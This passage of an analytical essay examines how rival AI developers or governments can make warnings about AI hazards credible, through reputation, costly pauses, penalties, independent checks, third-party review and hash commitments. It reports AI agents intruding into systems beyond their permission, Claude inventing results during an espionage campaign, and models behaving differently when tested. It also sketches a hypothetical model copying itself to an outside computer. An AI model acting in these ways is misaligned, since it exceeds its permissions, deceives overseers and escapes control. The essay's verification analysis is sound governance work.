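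Even an enemy sends true alerts while it is building a reputation for honesty, so the recipient benefits during that period. Sobel takes this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The danger is a sudden rise in the stakes. A recipient that knows the sender may be building trust for one large lie can take small precautions based on the sender's record and ask for more evidence before taking major ones.

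Honest mistakes make a dishonest sender harder to expose. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial insiders whose private information is sometimes wrong. An honest insider can also make a bad prediction, so the public cannot be sure that a false announcement was a lie. A manipulator can therefore mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

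Suppose a recipient is 90% confident that a sender is honest. Honest senders raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless periods, and dishonest ones in 30%. One false alarm lowers the recipient's confidence to 75%, and a second lowers it to 50%. If honest senders never made mistakes, the first false alarm would reduce that confidence to zero.

### When the race is nearly over

Both of these reasons for honesty depend on the value of being believed later. In Sartori's theory, a state protects its reputation because it expects to use it again. In Sobel's, an enemy tells the truth only until it has enough to gain from lying. A race to build a decisive AI system could weaken both reasons, because a false alert might help a state win the race, after which it might no longer need its reputation.

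Suppose the sender comes to believe there is a 50% chance that the race will end before the next period. Its discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which reduces the value of keeping the recipient's trust from 16 to about 2.7. A lie that gains the sender 10 is now worth telling even if the recipient is certain to discover it. The gain from lying may also be larger than before, since delaying a rival by a month matters most when the two rivals are a month apart.

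Hazards might become more likely as systems become more powerful, which would make trust more valuable. If the probability of a hazard rose from 10% to 15%, trust would be worth 6 per period instead of 4, but losing it would still mean a total loss of only 4.

If both sides knew which period would be the last, reputation would not deter false alerts in any period. In the last period the sender has no reputation to protect, so it lies and the recipient ignores it. The sender therefore has no future trust to lose in the period before, so it lies then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show that adding a little uncertainty about what the players want can restore the effect of reputation in a game with a fixed end. In the alert game, a small chance that the sender is honest by nature could make it worthwhile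 for a dishonest sender to imitate an honest one for a time, though it would stop before the end.

Nobody knows when the race will end, and the two sides may have different expectations. The sender's expectations matter more, because they determine whether it thinks its reputation is still worth protecting. A developer that tells investors it will have a decisive system within months therefore gives its rival a reason to doubt its alerts, even if the rival thinks the forecast is wrong.

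### Signals that cost something

A sender can support an alert with an act that a liar would not find worthwhile. Political scientists have mostly studied such acts as evidence of a government's willingness to fight. In 1970 Robert Jervis noted that many of the signals governments send require little sacrifice. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Jervis's comment that President John F. Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 barely improved America's military position "and they were cheap". Jervis reasoned that other governments should at least partly disregard such signals, which would make them rare or unimportant, yet much of international politics consists of them.

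Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not war follows. They can also tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them if they back down. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the model's logic for ruling out bluffing does not seem to work in every real case.

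Fearon's categories of sunk costs and tied hands need some adapting to alerts, because an alert is a claim about a fact. A cost that comes with every alert is a sunk cost. A deposit that the sender forfeits only if the alert proves false is closer to tied hands, because a sender with a true alert gets its money back.

A truthful sender keeps its average gain of 1 a period if it faces only a penalty for lies and nobody wrongly accuses it. If every alert instead costs it 15, and it sends one in 10% of periods, the average cost is 1.5 a period, which turns the gain into a net loss of 0.5. That is still better than the loss of 3 it would suffer if the recipient ignored its alerts. But a cost on every alert has a large advantage where secrecy is tight, because it can deter a liar even if the recipient never discovers any lies.

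### Pausing the same work

The most natural loss for an AI developer to accept is the one it asks its rival to accept. Suppose the sender pauses the same work for the same time and loses 15, perhaps 10 from the lead it would otherwise have gained and 5 from the delay itself.

| | Gain from the recipient's pause | Cost of the sender's own pause | Net gain from the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard, sender is lying | 10 | 15 | −5 |
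| Hazard is real, sender is truthful | 40 | 15 | 25 |

The truthful sender gains 40 from the recipient's pause because it gets 10 instead of losing 30. It is therefore willing to accept the loss from pausing too, while the liar would do better to stay silent. The same is true of any loss between 10 and 40. The recipient can believe the alert without knowing anything about the sender's character, as long as it has judged these gains and losses correctly.

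The gap between the two senders may be wider than the table suggests. A developer that has found a real fault probably wants to stop the affected work for its own safety, so part of the 15 is money it would have spent anyway. Quek describes a similar signal with "reducible costs", which the sender pays at once but can later offset if it carries out its threat. Preparing hospitals for casualties, for example, is useful to a government that expects to fight but wasteful for one that is bluffing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received a report that American hospitals had orders to make such preparations. It was among the key intelligence he saw just before writing to propose a peaceful settlement.

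A developer could do something similar by replacing the monitoring on its own models. If that cost 15 but prevented harm worth 12 when the fault was real, a truthful sender would lose only 3, while a liar would lose the full 15.

A small cost may not be enough to make an alert credible. Quek tested different signals on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory and judged whether it would carry out the threat. The threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. For most kinds of cost, including sunk costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than no cost, but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible costs made a difference at the low level. The respondents had nothing at stake and were judging threats by invented countries, so the results are only a rough guide to how a government would read an alert.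 In an earlier game experiment by Quek, receivers were equally likely to give way with or without a sunk-cost signal.

### When a matching pause proves little

The pause separates honest senders from liars only if a liar really loses 15. A liar that secretly kept more than a third of the work going would lose less than 10 and gain from the lie. It could also pause fully at first and resume work later, because a pause causes losses only while it lasts. Quek calls costs of this kind instalment costs and points out that a sender may stop incurring them. The recipient can reduce the risk by agreeing to pause for two weeks at a time and renewing only while the sender does the same. This works only if the recipient can tell whether the sender is still pausing, which usually requires evidence from the sender's data centres.

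A sender's record of keeping its promises may help the recipient somewhat. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, analyse a patient player who announces its intended action before each of a series of encounters and can build a reputation for honesty instead of for any particular action. A developer that had completed earlier pauses as announced would have such a reputation to lose. But this reputation, like any other, gives less protection near the end of a race.

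A developer can also lose too little from a real pause to be deterred from sending a false alert. One with a large lead might lose only 5 by stopping for a month, and one whose next computers were late might lose almost nothing. Either would gain from a false alert even if it paused as promised. A leader might even welcome a joint pause that preserved its lead.

The recipient doesn't need to know the exact cost. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the pause costs the sender less than 10. A sender with a cost that low would always send an alert, and any other would send one only if the hazard was real. An alert would then raise the probability of a hazard from 10% to 27%, enough to justify pausing. The signal would fail only if the recipient put the chance of such a low cost above 44%. The recipient could then ask for a more costly commitment, perhaps a pause in a project that matters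 more to the leader.

A pause that is too burdensome can also deter true alerts. If nearly all the harm from a real hazard would fall on the rival, the sender might lose only 3 from it. The sender would then gain 13 from a true alert but lose 15 from the pause, so it would not warn the rival.

Uncertainty can have the same effect. Real senders often suspect a hazard without being sure. If the sender in the alert game thinks a hazard has probability x, staying silent costs it 30x on average. If it sends an alert at a cost of c, it ends up with 10 − c. It therefore sends one only if:

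x > (c − 10) ÷ 30

At a cost of 15, the sender needs to be about 17% sure before sending an alert. At 25, it needs to be 50% sure, even though the recipient would want to pause at 20%. A cost of 16 would make the two thresholds equal. Real negotiators couldn't calculate the figure this precisely, but a well-chosen cost can offset the sender's bias, so that it sends alerts in about the same cases as the recipient would want them. A higher cost prevents false alerts but also leads the sender to withhold alerts the recipient would want.

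### Why punishing honest mistakes produces silence

Penalties can cause the same problem if they apply to every alert that proves false, whatever the sender believed. Let P be the average penalty for a false alert. A sender that is unsure will then send one only if:

x > (P − 10) ÷ (P + 30)

| What the sender pays | How sure it must be before it sends an alert |
|---|---|
| 15 with every alert | 17% |
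| 25 with every alert | 50% |
| 20 if the alert proves false | 20% |
| 40 if the alert proves false | 43% |
| 100 if the alert proves false | 69% |

A moderate penalty does little harm, and it burdens a sender with strong evidence less than a fixed cost would, because that sender is unlikely to incur it. But penalties may have to be large because lies are hard to discover. If it takes an expected penalty of 10 to deter a liar, and the recipient catches only 10% of lies, the penalty must be 100. Honest mistakes probably come to light much more often, since an honest sender keeps investigating and reports what it finds. If it always corrected its false alarms, it would incur a penalty of 100 for each one, while a liar would face an average of 10 per lie.

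A sender that was 60% sure of a real hazard would then say nothing. The recipient would carry on and lose 60 on average, instead of pausing and losing 20. A sender that had already raised a false alarm would be tempted to hide its mistake and leave the recipient paused.

A penalty that applied only to deliberate deception would avoid most of this. Suppose an inquiry catches half of all lies but mistakes 5% of honest false alarms for lies. A penalty of 20 would deter liars, while the average penalty for an honest false alarm would be only 1. The inquiry would need records of what the sender knew when it sent the alert, and a sender that wanted protection from wrongful blame would have a reason to keep them.

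The penalty for lying also has to be separate from any punishment for the incident. When OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion, it was reporting its own failure. If admitting an accident hurt a developer as much as being caught in a lie, the developer would have little reason to report an accident its rival hadn't noticed.

Even without formal penalties, concern for reputation can keep an honest party silent. Morris models an honest adviser who wants what the listener wants and a biased one who always wants the listener to take the stronger action. The listener doesn't know which is speaking. Both advisers want the listener to trust them later, so the honest one may hold back a true message because the biased one would have said the same thing.

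To apply Morris's two types of adviser to an alarm, suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest. An honest adviser reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time and reports what it finds, while a biased adviser always raises the alarm.

| What the adviser says | What turns out to be true | Chance that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Danger | 47% |
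| Alarm | No danger | 9% |
| No alarm | Either | 100% |

Even a correct alarm slightly damages the adviser's reputation, because an honest adviser misses some dangers and a biased one never does. A false alarm almost destroys that reputation. Staying quiet is the safest way to look honest, even when the adviser has missed a real danger. Morris finds that if the honest adviser cares enough about its reputation, messages carry no information. Staying quiet then doesn't make the honest adviser look more honest, because the biased adviser starts to do the same.

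In the model, caring about reputation also makes the biased adviser exaggerate less often and helps the listener learn whom to trust. Either of these benefits or the loss of honest advice can be the largest effect, depending on the model's parameters. Morris notes that this loss gives the listener a reason to promise not to hold today's message against the adviser tomorrow, if it could make the promise binding.

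Rival governments would find that promise hard to keep. An official who has just halted a valuable project because of a false alarm will trust the next alert less, and should, since the sender's error rate affects how likely that alert is to be true. But the official can lower an estimate of the sender's accuracy without accusing it of deceit. If the sender promptly explained what had gone wrong and corrected the fault in its monitoring, the recipient would have grounds to expect fewer errors in future. The same leniency would also protect a liar with a plausible excuse, so the recipient would have to look more closely at a sender whose mistakes kept occurring when it had the most to gain from a pause.

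## Checks made outside the sender's systems

Penalties and lost trust deter lying only if the recipient can find out that an alert was false. The recipient can partly check an alert without entering the sender's facilities by trying to reproduce the failure on its own models, searching its own networks for traces, or asking a third party. These checks are rarely conclusive, but they can still raise the recipient's estimate of the probability of a hazard to 20%, the level that justifies a pause in the alert game.

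### What a check is worth

Suppose the sender always raises the alarm, so an alert leaves the recipient's estimated probability of a real hazard at 10%. The recipient then runs a check that real hazards pass 90% of the time and fabricated ones 20% of the time. A fabricated hazard might pass because the recipient's models have an unrelated fault that looks like the one the alert describes.

| Out of 1,000 alerts | Real | Fabricated | Probability that the hazard is real |
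|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Fail the first check | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| Pass the first check | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Pass the first, fail the second | 9 | 144 | 6% |
| Pass both | 81 | 36 | 69% |

Passing one check is enough to justify a pause that costs 20, but a pause that costs 50 requires passing two. The 69% figure depends on the checks being independent, so that a fabrication that passes the first is no more likely than any other to pass the second.

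The check is useful even against a sender that always raises the alarm. A recipient that pauses only when an alert passes the check loses 6.4 per situation on average, compared with 10 if it ignores every alert. If it can wait for the alert to pass the check twice, the loss falls to about 4.2.

Checking before pausing also makes lying less profitable. A fabricated alert now produces a pause only 20% of the time, so it earns the sender an average of 2 instead of 10. A penalty of 2.5 for each lie caught would cancel that gain. If the recipient paused first and caught 80% of lies later, the penalty would have to be 12.5.

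A sender that knows how the recipient will check an alert can choose a story that is likely to pass. If 50% of fabrications passed, passing the check would raise the probability that the alert is true to only 17%, and the recipient would not pause. The check can justify a pause only if fewer than about 40% of fabrications pass, so the recipient has a reason to keep some of its methods secret.

### Which alerts a recipient can check

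How well a check separates real hazards from invented ones depends mostly on where the evidence is. The table lists alerts from easiest to hardest to check.

| What the alert reports | What the recipient can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software both sides use | Run the attack on its own copy | Whether anyone has exploited the flaw |
| Misbehaviour by a publicly available model | Repeat the test on that model | How often it happens in normal use |
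| An intrusion into the recipient's network | Search its logs | Who or what carried it out |
| A fault caused by a common training method | Try to reproduce it on its own models | What a failed attempt means |
| A discovery the sender keeps secret | Look for it independently, or ask someone who has seen it | Nearly everything, unless one of these works |
| A loss of control inside a closed laboratory | Look for effects outside | Nearly everything, unless something gets out |

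Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer confirm who sent a message, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

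Anyone could test that claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the discoverer of a full attack can send others the code and let them see whether it recovers keys. Anthropic's second result, a faster attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, is harder to check because the speed-up is subtler. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but experts may still need to confirm that the formal statement means what the discoverer intended.

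Anthropic could publish the details because no working system depended on HAWK. If the flaw were in software that people rely on, the code that would convince the recipient would also let the recipient attack others.

In the cases at the bottom of the table, the recipient has no code to run and no logs to search. It can only look for other evidence that would exist if the alert were true. For example, copies of an escaped model would need computing power, so the recipient could ask its cloud companies to look for unexplained use. If the sender supplied a digital fingerprint of the model's files, the companies could search for exact copies without seeing the original. A match would strongly support the alert, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence against it, because a small change to the files would alter the fingerprint and an incident confined to the laboratory would leave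 no copies elsewhere.

### Reproducing a failure

To reproduce a reported failure, the recipient needs to know which kind of model failed, what tools and instructions it had, and how often the failure occurred. It can then set up a similar model on isolated machines and repeat the test. The frequency determines how many runs it needs. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and 300 runs have a 95% chance.

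Competitors have already tested each other's released models. In 2025, OpenAI tested two Claude models and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, a finding that is easier to believe because it favored a competitor. But a test of a released model may reveal little about an unreleased one. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare service lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so a public model's refusal to do the same would not have disproved OpenAI's account.

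A recipient learns more from reproducing a reported fault than from failing to reproduce it. Suppose a real fault in the sender's model has a 50% chance of appearing in the recipient's, because the two models differ in ways neither side knows about, while a fabricated fault has a 5% chance of seeming to appear. If the recipient initially puts the probability that the fault is real at 10%, reproducing it raises that probability to 53%, while failing to reproduce it lowers it only to 5.5%.

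A recipient that can't reproduce the reported failure in its own models may still learn what it most needs to know. If the alert asks it to suspend training because its models share a fault, whether its own models would fail matters more to it than whether the sender's model did. A clean result is a reason to continue training, unless the tests are too weak to find the fault. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a clean result may not show how they behave outside one. This reasoning doesn't apply to an escaped model, which could harm the recipient whether or not its own models have the same fault.

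Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose rules for matching a claim to the evidence others can examine. They are writing about papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, mostly ones claiming that a model is safe, but an alert raises the same problem. Their proposal has three levels:

- If publishing the evidence is safe, researchers release enough for others to rerun the test, and the claim can have full force.
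- If publication is dangerous, approved reviewers examine the evidence in confidence, and the claim can be strong but qualified.
- If even confidential review is impossible, researchers must narrow the claim and cannot use it to justify releasing a model.

Under the third rule, a government that let nobody examine its evidence could still ask a rival to look for a fault, but it could not expect the rival to halt training for six months. The rule would sometimes be too strict for alerts, because a real hazard is just as dangerous when the evidence is secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues also show how far current practice is from the first level. Several outside bodies evaluated Claude Mythos Preview after its release in April 2026, but Anthropic had redacted key parts of its risk report, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

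### The espionage campaign without indicators

A recipient can search its own network only if it knows what to look for. Security teams usually share "indicators of compromise", such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the digital fingerprints of its files. Anthropic published no indicators in November 2025 when it released *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on an attack that the company attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

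According to the report, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who criticised the lack of indicators. Others doubted the story's main claim. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic corrected its announcement the next day. It had first said the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

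The report partly addressed the complaint about indicators. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Those organisations could search their own logs if they had received enough detail, though the public could not. Anthropic also made the story less impressive by reporting that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work.

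Published indicators would have proved less than the critics implied, because the attackers mostly used common, freely available tools whose traces would also turn up in unrelated attacks. As in the Australian case, a victim's logs could help confirm an intrusion, but only the AI company had the records that could show whether the AI had done 80% of the work or 20%.

Later events have made it much harder to doubt that AI can carry out such attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Another OpenAI model had got into the Medicare service in June. These incidents counter much of Tentler's objection, although they involved newer models. They do not confirm how much of the 2025 campaign Claude ran, and they have no bearing on whether the Chinese state was behind it.

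Beijing would have had particular reason to doubt the story, because Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and could gain politically from a story about Chinese hackers. But the story also revealed that spies had used one of Anthropic's main products to attack organizations like its customers, and a company would be unlikely to invent that.

### When two reports are really one

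The 69% figure is wrong if the second report only repeats the first. Suppose one agency checks an alert and finds that it passes, and a second agency takes its word and announces the same result. The second agency would have made that announcement whether the hazard was real or fabricated, so the probability stays at 33%, and ten more such announcements would not raise it.

Often the recipient cannot tell whether the second agency did its own work.

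| Chance that the second report only repeats the first | Probability of a hazard after both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69% |
| 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 100% | 33% |

Two checks can also overlap even when different people carry them out. If two laboratories test their models with the same prompts from the sender, misleading prompts can fool both laboratories.

### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

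A warning about weaknesses in cryptography drew many supporters within days, but outsiders could not tell how many of them had examined the evidence.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes two messages that were hard to reconcile. The joint statement described no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Neither message identified the affected systems.

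British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, soon joined the call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre endorsed the advice and also said the discovery was valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as telling journalists on 3 December "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He also said the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had made the discovery were for the NSA.

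On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies had reported them to the US government. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, but they said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

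By then the warning had at least a dozen public supporters. The eight companies had endorsed the government's advice, which they could do without seeing any mathematics. The British agency may have checked the discovery, since it has the expertise and Whitehouse called the discovery valid without qualification. But he did not say publicly that the agency had checked it, and NCSC presented its written advice as a response to the US advisory. For an outsider, his confirmation is therefore stronger evidence than a repetition of the warning, but weaker than a full second check.

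The best evidence of independence is that two competitors found weaknesses separately, but the statement does not specify whether they found the same ones. Without the dates, outsiders also cannot judge whether one company began looking after hearing rumours of the other's success.

The companies brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A hurried migration is expensive, so this makes it less likely that they made up the discovery. But they would have had to migrate eventually and lose only the cost of doing it sooner, so the signal is weaker than it looks. Most recipients would also have had to migrate eventually, and governments had been recommending the move for years, so they could follow the advice without being sure of the discovery.

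Withholding the details made it hard for outsiders to judge the severity. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offered three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*: an attack that ordinary computers could run, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way of correcting quantum computers' errors. The first could be far more urgent than the other two, but he said no public information favoured any of them.

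People speculated about what the statements left out. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes online fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within weeks. Segal, in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, notes that Elon Musk declared older protocols insecure and that the price of bitcoin fell, although the agencies had not said that current encryption was broken. In China, the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现* (2026) that the American statements used conflicting language about the risk and that neither explained what the discoveries would do.

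China could use its own models to look for the weaknesses. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. But if the American warning doesn't name an algorithm, a search that finds nothing would be only weak evidence against it. Naming one would make the warning easier to check but also show an attacker where to look. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes cryptographic proofs that confirm a result without revealing it, which might avoid this dilemma.

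Anthropic had handled a different discovery more openly the same week. On 30 November it published four papers on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, one of which described a theoretical quantum attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an outside panel saw the results before publication and calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Because the attack was so impractical, Anthropic could let others examine it, and their assessment quickly corrected rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption.

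### Which third parties a recipient should believe

The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a panel of 21 people from universities and companies in several countries, who serve in a personal capacity. A similar panel could examine an AI developer's evidence in confidence and give a rival its assessment, though the rival would then have to decide whether to believe the panel.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that neutrality can make a third-party mediator less believable. In his model, two states are bargaining and a mediator knows whether one of them is willing to fight. A mediator that cares only about peace will always tell the other state that its opponent will fight, because this encourages a concession and makes war less likely. The state therefore ignores the warning. It can believe the same warning from a mediator on its side, because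 that mediator would tell it to hold firm if the opponent were unwilling to fight.

The same reasoning applies to a third party that reviews an alert and recommends for or against a pause. Suppose the third parties below all assign a loss of 100 to an unprevented hazard, as the recipient in the alert game does, but assign different losses to a pause.

| Third party | Cost it gives a pause | Recommends a pause if the hazard's probability is at least |
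|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation with no stake in the recipient's work | 1 | 1% |
| Close ally of the recipient | 20 | 20% |
| Company that sells chips to the recipient | 40 | 40% |

The safety organisation would recommend a pause in nearly every case, so its recommendation is weak evidence of a hazard. The ally's recommendation would be stronger evidence, because the ally would recommend a pause exactly when the recipient would want it to. The chip company's would be stronger still. The order is reversed for advice against a pause. If the safety organisation gave that advice, the recipient could be almost certain that there was no hazard, whereas the chip company might give it to protect its sales.

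Like the chip company, HAWK's designers had every reason to defend their work, but according to Birch they confirmed Anthropic's finding and withdrew the scheme. Their confirmation is more persuasive than one from an expert with nothing to lose.

Kydd's argument poses a problem for a channel between Washington and Beijing, because Beijing would most readily believe reviewers who share its interests, and American developers would be least willing to show those reviewers secret records. The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists no member at a Chinese institution, so Beijing might discount its judgement on an American alert however careful the work was. A joint panel with reviewers chosen by each side could help if the sender let the rival's reviewers see enough of the records.

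The problem is smaller when others can check a third party's claims. Kydd's mediator sends cheap talk, but a reviewer that publishes its measurements, or expects later events to expose its mistakes, is less free to say whatever would produce its preferred outcome.

### The "dirty bomb" inspections

In October 2022, inspectors were able to test a warning within days. On 23 October, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts by telephone that Ukraine might be preparing to use a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with conventional explosives. The American, British and French governments jointly rejected the allegation as transparently false and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation.

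Before any inspection, Western governments rejected Russia's claim that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb. They already thought this unlikely because Ukraine had little to gain from contaminating its own territory and alienating its allies. Russia also had an obvious motive to make the claim, since it could use the story to weaken support for Ukraine or to prepare an excuse for its own attack. An unsupported alert from such a sender would hardly have changed those governments' estimate.

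Russia then made its story easier to check by naming places and publishing pictures. Slovenia's government recognised one photograph as an old image, unrelated to Ukraine, that its radioactive waste agency had used in a presentation. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear material, to visit the sites. IAEA inspectors went to a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a uranium-processing plant in Zhovti Vody and a machine-building plant in Dnipro. On 3 November the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials at the three sites. The inspectors had also taken environmental samples for laboratory analysis.

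The inspections were strong evidence against the claims about those sites. Suppose a government had put the probability of a secret project there at 5%, and inspectors had an 80% chance of finding traces of a real one. A clean report would lower the probability to about 1%. The report would have less effect on the broader allegation, because a dirty bomb can use radioactive material from hospitals or industry, and someone could assemble it almost anywhere.

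Governments that were not already committed to Russia's story had good reason to accept the IAEA's report. The agency relies on measurements and established procedures, and it has published unwelcome findings about other countries, including uranium particles at undeclared sites in Iran. This weakens a possible objection based on Kydd's mediator, that an agency concerned only with preventing escalation might have reported a clean result whatever it found.

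An AI alert would be harder to check by inspection, even if a comparable agency existed. The IAEA already had a legal agreement with Ukraine, inspectors who knew the country's nuclear sites, and declarations to check their findings against. It had visited one of the sites about a month earlier. Ukraine, which had been accused, also wanted the inspectors to come, whereas an AI developer reporting its own accident may not want anyone to see the laboratory where it happened.

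### Asking different senders about different things

The economist Marco Battaglini showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) that a recipient can sometimes learn the whole truth from two informed but biased experts by using each one's answer for a different part of the decision, rather than only checking whether they agree.

Suppose the recipient of an alert must decide how long to pause training and how much to spend on network security. Two senders know that the best response is a two-week pause and $30 million in spending. A rival developer wants the pause to last 26 weeks but has no interest in distorting the security budget. A security company that hopes to sell its services wants the recipient to spend $80 million but doesn't care how long the pause lasts.

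The recipient should ask the developer about the budget and the security company about the pause. If it ignores what the developer says about the pause, the developer cannot gain by lying about the budget. Since the security company also has no reason to misstate the length of the pause, the recipient can learn both answers without checking either.

Battaglini's result also covers cases in which each sender has a stake in both decisions. The recipient then has to divide the question differently, so that each sender's answer can move the decision only in a direction where that sender has nothing to gain. This works unless the two senders' biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite ones. The method is unavailable when there is only one thing to decide, such as the length of a pause. Two senders may still reveal the truth in that case if their biases are small enough, but Battaglini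 found that this depends on the recipient reacting implausibly when their reports conflict.

For two senders to be fully honest, both must know the truth, the recipient must know what each one wants, and the senders must not coordinate their answers. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed in *Multi-Sender Cheap Talk with Restricted State Spaces* (2008) that full honesty can also break down when the possible answers have limits, such as when a pause cannot be shorter than zero. After an accident in a closed laboratory, the hardest requirement to meet is probably finding a second sender who knows what happened. Another competitor would be a poor choice even if it knew, because it would also gain from a longer pause.

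## Records and proofs the sender can supply

If only the sender witnessed an accident, the recipient can't go back and observe it. But the sender can make its records hard to alter, or prove something about them without handing them over. The tools range from digital fingerprints, which take a moment to compute, to proofs that can take more than a day. Several of them work only if the sender started using them before it knew what it would need to prove.

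### Committing to a log on day 1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces a fingerprint usually written as 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. A sender can therefore give a rival the fingerprint of a record today and show the record later. Cryptographers call the fingerprint a commitment, and they call the later disclosure "opening" the commitment.

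Suppose a developer's model copies itself to an outside computer. By the end of day 1 the developer has a log of eight entries but isn't ready to tell its rival anything.

1. The developer attaches a different long random number to each entry and computes a fingerprint of each pair.
2. It sends the rival the eight fingerprints in order.
3. On day 10 it sends an alert, along with four of the entries and their random numbers.
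4. The rival recomputes those four fingerprints and compares them with the ones it has held since day 1.

| Entry | What the log records | Opened on day 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers start a test of the model | No |
| 2 | An engineer changes the model's instructions | No |
| 3 | The model copies files to an outside computer | Yes |
| 4 | A monitor raises an alarm | Yes |
| 5 | Staff cut the network connection | Yes |
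| 6 | Staff name the training method they suspect | No |
| 7 | The outside copy answers a request | Yes |
| 8 | Staff plan a search for more copies | No |

If the fingerprints match, the rival knows that the four entries existed word for word on day 1 and that the developer is holding back four others, but it learns nothing about what those four contain. Without the random numbers, the rival could guess a short entry, compute its fingerprint and see whether it matched.

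The rival still doesn't know whether the entries are true. Entry 2 could also change their meaning, since it may show that an engineer told the model to copy itself. The rival can see that something is missing and ask for it, but a refusal wouldn't prove much, because the developer has an honest reason to hide entry 6 and the rival can't tell whether a withheld entry is of that kind.

The commitment does stop a sender from making up its story later. In the alert game, where the sender always raises the alarm, 900 of 1,000 alerts are false. If every truthful sender committed on day 1 and half of the liars invented their records afterward, requiring a matching commitment would exclude that half. The other liars, who planned ahead, would still pass the check, so the probability of a hazard would rise only from 10% to 18%, just short of the 20% at which the recipient should pause.

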